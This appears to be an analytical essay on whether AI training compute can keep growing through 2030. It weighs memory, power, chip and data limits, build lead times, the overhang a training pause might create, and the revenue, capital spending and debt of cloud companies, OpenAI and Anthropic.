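The memory shortage has the clearest expected duration. Epoch AI wrote in May that all three HBM manufacturers were effectively sold out and that the bottleneck would probably last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Heim says that memory makers also lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and that only a few companies can build them. The shortage has made phones, laptops and gaming cards more expensive.

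Manufacturers have reasons to be cautious about expanding. According to Heim, TSMC could go bankrupt if it built a factory and used less than 80% of its capacity, so it is reluctant to build for customers who may not come. It still planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Makers of gas turbines, which data centres want for their own power plants, had seen no growth for a decade before AI companies asked for several times their usual output.

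Forecasts of power demand differ widely. The International Energy Agency projects that electricity use by the world's data centres will double by 2030, according to Scientific American. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Patel's figures imply about 150 GW of new AI capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2028. If the United States keeps its 70% share, it would have to supply about 105 GW, roughly twice Anthropic's minimum. Patel treats his figure for 2028 as close to an upper bound and notes that New York and Texas are restricting new data centres.

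Power shortages could outlast the memory shortage. Epoch AI found in 2024 that new power plants in the US waited about five years on average for a grid connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by building gas or solar plants on site, which can take under two years.

### How large could a training run be by 2030?

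In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Expected supply | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
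| Communication delay | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Together, the limits allowed a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Training compute growing fourfold a year would reach about the same size by 2030, so Epoch AI concluded that the trend could continue until then if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

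The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the model's 16,000 chips needed 27 megawatts (MW). A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large as Llama's. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed fourfold, 8-bit arithmetic to halve it and longer training to cut it to a third. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). American data centres would have about 30 GW for AI in 2030, and the best-supplied company could use about 8 GW of it for one run.

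This estimate of the power supply now looks far too low. If Patel is right that the world is adding 30 GW in 2026 and that 70% of it goes to the United States, American AI capacity is growing by 21 GW in one year. The largest known site, at about 1.1 GW, has already reached the bottom of the range Epoch AI gave for 2030.

Chip supply is also ahead of schedule. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the supply, the world needs about 100 million. Starting from The Decoder's figure of 15 million, capacity that grows 2.5-fold a year passes 100 million in early 2028. Epoch AI was right that packaging and HBM would limit production more than logic. It was also close on packaging, where TSMC had announced growth of 60% a year. TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, and Counterpoint Research's *TSMC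 Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projects 100,000 by the end of 2026, which is growth of about 63% a year.

The data estimate has become more doubtful. Epoch AI counted about 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web and roughly 400 trillion more from images and video, and used Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. If r is that ratio and D the number of tokens available, the largest run is:

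**C = 6 × D² / r**

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that mixture-of-experts models need far more data. In experiments he cites, a model that used one in 32 of its experts' weights for each token needed about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter suited its own data, which suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for such a model. That would shrink the largest run twelvefold and lower the bottom of Epoch AI's range from 6 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, barely above what the fivefold trend implies for late 2026.

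Developers have some ways around this. Nesov cites experiments in which training on the same text five times worked almost as well as training on five times as much new text, though the data sets were much smaller. Developers could also use less extreme mixture-of-experts designs, which would be somewhat less efficient, or have models generate training data. Epoch AI thought that generating the data might double the compute a training run needs, and left such data out of its estimate.

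Communication delay limits the size of training runs because a network has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Each layer takes at least about 110 microseconds per batch on eight linked GPUs, however many other chips are available, and larger models have more layers and need more batches. But training runs would reach the other limits well before this one. Even if data centres shared updates around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, each exchange would take 110 milliseconds, which allows 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that is enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

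If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2029. Patel's account of Claude Mythos suggests that the largest runs have fallen behind that pace. He says Anthropic pre-trained the model on less than 200 MW for about two months, though the company had far more power in total. H100s using 200 MW at a third of peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Chips three to five times as efficient would perform 6 × 10^26 to 10^27, compared with about 10^27 on the trend for early 2026. These estimates exclude reinforcement learning. Patel attributes the run's limited size to the difficulty of coordinating clusters, and Anthropic used most of its compute for experiments and customers.

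### Longer waits and a possible slowdown after 2028

Epoch AI has also argued that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build.

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
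| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to a project's lead time. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase at once, so they raise spending in steps and wait to see what each step earns. When projects take longer, investors wait longer before the next step. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

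The best objection is that companies secure capacity in advance. Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed contracts for much of the capacity they will use in 2027, and he expects OpenAI to grow from 2 GW to more than 5 GW during 2026. Builders can also work much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since then. So there is no sign yet of the predicted slowdown in data centres. The argument for a slowdown is stronger for chip factories, which take longer to build. AI will need new ones once it is using all the capacity of the existing ones.

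Nesov expects rising costs to slow the growth of training compute. By his estimate, the computing power of the largest training systems grew 160-fold from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to Stargate Abilene in 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. A system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI becomes far more useful. If spending then stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Compute would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, then take until about 2050 to grow 2,000-fold again.

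The weak point in Nesov's forecast is the date at which spending stops growing, because it depends on how much money AI earns. Patel expects the industry to invest more than $2 trillion in 2028, and $140 billion for one system would be a small part of that. Readers have also objected to Nesov's growth rate after the slowdown. One calculated a rate of about 1.56-fold a year from chip production instead, assuming that output grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold. Nesov accepted that the second 2,000-fold increase might come by 2045. Another reader thought growth could be slower still, since chips improve partly because companies keep spending more on chip research.

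### Would a pause in training create a new overhang?

If developers paused large training runs while construction continued, they would have more chips to train on afterwards. This would be a hardware overhang, because many of those chips would have been serving customers during the pause and their owners could divert them to training. The table shows how much larger the first run after the pause could be, depending on what continues during it.

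| Length of pause | Largest site keeps doubling every 7 months | Only compute per dollar improves, by 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05× | 1.02× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| 1 year | 3.3× | 1.5× |
| 2 years | 11× | 2.2× |

Even in the middle column, where the first run after the pause would only return to the earlier trend, that run would be a sudden jump, and researchers would have had no practice with models of intermediate size.

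AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables caught up with their earlier trend after a pause, but technical difficulties rather than an outside event had caused the pause. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that better production methods had built up during the ban and made alcohol much cheaper. A discussion of the study adds the US Navy between the world wars as a possible case, but the navies of the other great powers show nothing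 similar.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers leave an industry that might face another one. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so those inputs improve more slowly. But jet engines kept improving without demand from fast cars, which were a negligible part of their market.

A reader of AI Impacts replied that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, while AI may depend more on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. This is a good reason not to rely too much on the historical cases, but it holds only if chipmakers keep investing. Nearly all HBM and most advanced packaging now go to AI, so a long pause that also cut sales of AI services would remove those suppliers' main source of demand. A short pause that affected only large training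 runs would leave most of that demand in place, because final runs use a minority of developers' compute.

The pauses of 2026 were too short and too narrow to settle the question. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the rate in the table, the largest site would have grown by about 5% in two weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. Its competitors could continue training, and chip deliveries continued. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters.

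Patel sees one way caution could slow construction. When OpenAI and Anthropic hold back their best models, they earn less from each megawatt and can't bid as much for new capacity. If a pause lasted long enough to have that effect, fewer chips would be available when it ended.

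## Can revenue and investment pay for the next tenfold increases?

In 2020 a large technology company could have paid for the biggest training run with a small part of its research budget, since GPT-3 cost around $5 million. A site that can train today's largest models costs tens of billions of dollars. Companies pay for such sites with revenue from AI customers, profits from older businesses such as advertising, and, increasingly, money raised by selling shares and borrowing. Investors supply that money because they expect AI revenue to keep growing, so a further tenfold increase in compute depends on that revenue as well as on chips and power.

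### The companies that build

Businesses and individuals pay OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. The two developers pay cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power, and the cloud companies pay for chips and buildings.

So far the cloud companies have paid most of the upfront cost. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its own capital spending was only $482 million. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic has begun buying the chips for some sites itself, and that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost.

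The table shows what the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026 and what they spent in the third quarter. The plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the quarterly figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending.

| $ billion | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
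|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | over 50 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 35 | −2.1 |
| Total | 720–740 | 207 | about −26 |

A year earlier, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Their businesses no longer bring in enough to pay for what they build. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The companies have used up much of the room that existing profits gave them to spend more, so further increases must be funded by higher earnings or by investors.

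Fitzgerald puts the quarter's spending slightly higher, at over $210 billion, or 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024. Their yearly spending has therefore almost tripled in two years, growing 1.7-fold a year. Compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, so they can buy about 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before, which matches Epoch AI's figure for growth in AI chip sales.

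For 2027, Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That would be roughly 1.6 times the 2026 total, though the bank may be counting more than four companies. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which now runs the Colossus data centres, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, after $88.1 billion of investment this year. The estimates here leave out the SpaceX figure because a second-hand report is weak evidence for a tripling.

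### The developers' income and promises

Anthropic's results come from its filing with the American stock-market regulator. OpenAI has published no accounts. Its revenue figure first appeared in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which cites one unnamed person. Its loss figures come from documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

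| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | almost 3× | 12× |
| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Compute still to pay for | $856 billion planned, 2026–2030 | $895 billion committed, to 2045 |

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Adjusted margins leave out costs such as shares given to staff. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

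OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. Companies usually calculate that figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so it isn't money received. It can also mislead, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, because the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier was $20 billion higher.

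OpenAI's compute budget is a plan, and a fast-growing one. It told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July presentation, which the Financial Times saw, forecasts revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. Over the five years, revenue comes to $840 billion, so compute alone would cost more than OpenAI earns. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* adds $262 billion of other costs. The shortfall is then:

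**$840 billion − $856 billion − $262 billion = −$278 billion**

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which on this forecast would run out in 2028.

Anthropic has $895 billion in contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), almost all for compute. They run to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over the 19 years, it would be $47 billion a year, not much more than the about $39 billion a year that Anthropic is spending at its third-quarter pace. The payments are unlikely to be even, though. Tully counts $630 billion in seven large contracts and reports that Anthropic must pay 70% of it, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

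Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to put toward these obligations at the end of September. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. About $2 billion of that went to its founders. The company now has roughly half of what it can't avoid paying, and has to earn or raise the rest.

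### What ten and a hundred gigawatt sites' worth of compute would cost

Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. If the largest site's computing capacity and power keep growing at their recent rates, 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, a site with ten times the compute would open in 23 months and need about 5 gigawatts.

Equipment accounts for 80% of the $38 billion cost of today's site, or about $30 billion. Ten times as much would cost $304 billion at today's prices, but in 23 months each dollar should buy 2.16 times as much compute, reducing the cost to $141 billion. Buildings and power equipment, at $7.6 billion per gigawatt, add $38 billion, for a total of $179 billion. After another 23 months of the same growth, a site with a hundred times today's compute would need 25 gigawatts and cost $842 billion.

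The table compares these costs with the four companies' planned 2026 spending, taken as $730 billion, and with annual US GDP, taken as $30 trillion.

| Compute | Opens | Cost at today's prices | Cost with cheaper chips | Share of 2026 capital spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | late 2026 | $38 billion | $38 billion | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10× | autumn 2028 | $380 billion | $179 billion | 25% | 0.6% |
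| 100× | autumn 2030 | $3.8 trillion | $842 billion | 115% | 2.8% |

If chips improve at the older rate of 38% a year, the larger sites cost about $200 billion and $1.1 trillion instead.

The tenfold site looks affordable, because its builder would spread the $179 billion over two years or more, and Epoch AI already expects Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost over $100 billion. The hundredfold site would cost more than the four companies together now spend in a year, and they also have to build for other customers and in other places.

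Today one gigawatt site takes about 5% of the four companies' yearly capital spending. If the largest site kept that share, their total spending would have to reach $3.4 trillion a year for the tenfold site and $16 trillion, over half of US GDP, for the hundredfold one. Even Dylan Patel's forecast of more than $2 trillion of investment in 2028 is well below $3.4 trillion. So the largest site will have to take a growing share of that spending, or grow more slowly than it has since 2024.

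### Is AI earning enough?

Recent revenue growth supports the view that AI companies can afford to keep increasing training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from a little under $5 billion a year earlier. That is more than a fivefold increase, as fast as training compute for the largest language models has been growing. Anthropic's revenue has also grown faster than its compute costs. According to Hindustan Times, its second-quarter revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were 300% higher.

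But revenue, like early training budgets, grew fast partly because it started low. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. OpenAI's forecast to 2030 implies growth of only 1.8-fold a year. If OpenAI spent a constant share of its revenue on training, and compute per dollar improved by 49% a year, its training compute would grow 2.6-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about two years and five months, a year longer than if compute grew fivefold a year.

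Anthropic's filing also shows how much the price of compute matters. Tully reports that the company earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The nine-month totals in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* imply that this fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter, when compute cost nearly $10 billion. About half of that went on capacity rented under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Price cuts also reduced revenue growth by $600 million. Anthropic expects the ratio to recover once cheaper long-term capacity opens, but competition could keep prices down and prevent that, and one quarter of data isn't enough to tell which will happen.

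The sites have customers other than the two developers' training teams, so a single training run doesn't have to earn back the cost of the whole site. Demand for rented computing is strong. Sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, grew 48% in a year, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled while its cloud operating income more than tripled (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*). Amazon's cloud sales grew 39%.

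The older businesses that help pay for construction are growing more slowly. Love and Soper report that Google's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters and Amazon's at their slowest since at least 2022. Google's management has admitted that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. AI may therefore reduce some of the profits that companies rely on to build it.

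### Chips that lose a third of their value each year

Compute per dollar improves by 49% a year, so the equipment in a one-gigawatt site loses a third of its value, or about $10 billion, in its first year. That loss is eleven times the site's annual operating cost. The owner therefore has to put the site to full use at once, unlike a railway, which can wait a decade for enough passengers.

The best reply is that old chips have recently become more expensive to rent, as Newman reports for the H100. A chip's value depends on what customers will pay for its output, and while chips are scarce, customers will pay well even for old ones. The higher rents are good evidence about 2026, but they depend on the shortage. Once new factories end it, old chips should lose value as usual, and companies that borrowed against them would be hurt most.

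Record profits partly hide this cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX together made a net profit of $141.6 billion in the third quarter, 20.8% more than a year earlier, according to LaC News24. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it, so most of the cost isn't deducted from profit in the quarter of purchase. If the four big builders spread their $207 billion over five years, that quarter's purchases will reduce profits by about $10 billion a quarter until 2031. After a year of similar purchases, the charge would be about $41 billion a quarter, before allowing for old equipment that drops out of the accounts.

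Debt makes a disappointing return more dangerous because lenders must be repaid whatever AI earns. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* also describes a $40 billion deal in which SpaceX leases chips and servers through the investment firm Apollo. The bonds equal only 42% of the $515 billion that Fitzgerald's four companies spent on capital projects in those months, and less if Oracle's bonds are excluded. Debt is rising quickly, but from a level that these companies can manage with their large profits, whereas OpenAI has no older business to support it if AI returns disappoint.

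### A few companies paying one another

OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's commitments together come to $1.75 trillion. The cloud companies are building partly because of those promises, but neither customer has shown it can make steady profits. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, so if it failed they would lose both a customer and an investment.

Some of the money also comes from chip makers and returns to them as sales. NVIDIA agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and Anthropic will spend heavily on computing that runs partly on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom are also backing Meta's sale of securities. A chip maker that finances its customers can report strong sales for a while even if those customers earn too little to pay for the chips.

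But circular money doesn't explain most of the demand. NVIDIA's purchase was about an eighth of Anthropic's share sale, and investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, in a week when technology shares fell. The number of paying customers outside the industry has also grown sharply. In September, Anthropic had over 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Some of this revenue may be less dependable than it looks, because other AI developers buy the output of Anthropic's models to train their own. Anthropic is trying to limit this practice, but hasn't disclosed how much it earns from it.

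*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes in the company's favour that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money in its whole history. That figure leaves out spending by the cloud companies, which had bought most of the hardware and had negative cash flows. But Anthropic's revenue from customers at least covered most of what it paid the cloud companies to use that hardware.

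### How a disappointing model could stop the growth

Before funding the next site, investors will look at what the last one earned. A one-gigawatt site has to bring in about $15 billion a year to cover $10 billion in equipment depreciation, $0.9 billion in operating costs and $3.8 billion for a 10% return on the investment. By the same calculation, the tenfold site would need $69 billion a year, not counting the developer's staff and other costs.

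The income per site therefore has to rise 4.7-fold in 23 months, or 2.2-fold a year. Anthropic would comfortably exceed that rate even at its slower third-quarter pace, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year. At the growth rate OpenAI forecasts, income per site would only triple in those 23 months, to about $44 billion, more than a third short of what the tenfold site needs. The hundredfold site would have to earn about $320 billion a year by 2030, nearly all the revenue OpenAI expects that year.

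Judging by these numbers, money could slow the growth before chips or power do. If a developer uses ten times as much compute on a model and customers find it only slightly more useful, revenue grows less than planned, investors value the developer less highly, and the next site becomes harder to finance. If that site is smaller as a result, the next model also improves less. GPT-4.5 was a mild case, since OpenAI followed it with a model that probably took less compute to train.

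Investors are already reacting to companies' financial results. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. At the lower valuation, raising $80 billion means giving up 5.3% of the company instead of 4%, which makes growth slightly more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results but kept its spending plan. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries by outside suppliers.

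OpenAI is more exposed, because its forecast requires new money by 2028, about when the tenfold site would open. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also said in September that it would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Private investors may still supply the money, but a weak model in 2027 could make it harder to raise.

Compute would keep growing for a year or two after investors lost interest, because Anthropic is contractually bound to pay for most of its reserved capacity even if its revenue disappoints, and builders will finish sites that are nearly complete. The chips might then become very cheap to rent, leaving a hardware overhang for anyone who could still use them, much as the games market once did.

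### Figures that would show a break

| Figure | Latest | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the big cloud companies in 2027 | up to $1,163 billion (estimate) | plans close to the 2026 level |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute | about $1.70 | further falls after cheaper capacity opens |
| OpenAI's revenue for 2026 | $22 billion in nine months | less than about $13.6 billion in the fourth quarter |
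| Rent for older chips such as the H100 | rising in spring 2026 | a fall of more than a third in a year |
| OpenAI's cash | enough until 2028 | a failure to raise more in 2027 |

The 2027 spending plans are the most useful of these, because they cover the most money and the companies should publish them early in the year, as they did in January 2026. If spending stayed flat, the compute it buys would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue will show whether it can meet its forecast. At September's pace that revenue would be $12.5 billion, so it needs to grow somewhat further to meet the forecast.

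Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to whether it can pay for more compute. Most of its $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter was an accounting charge on loans that investors can convert into shares. The charge grows when investors value the company more highly, which can make the reported loss larger.
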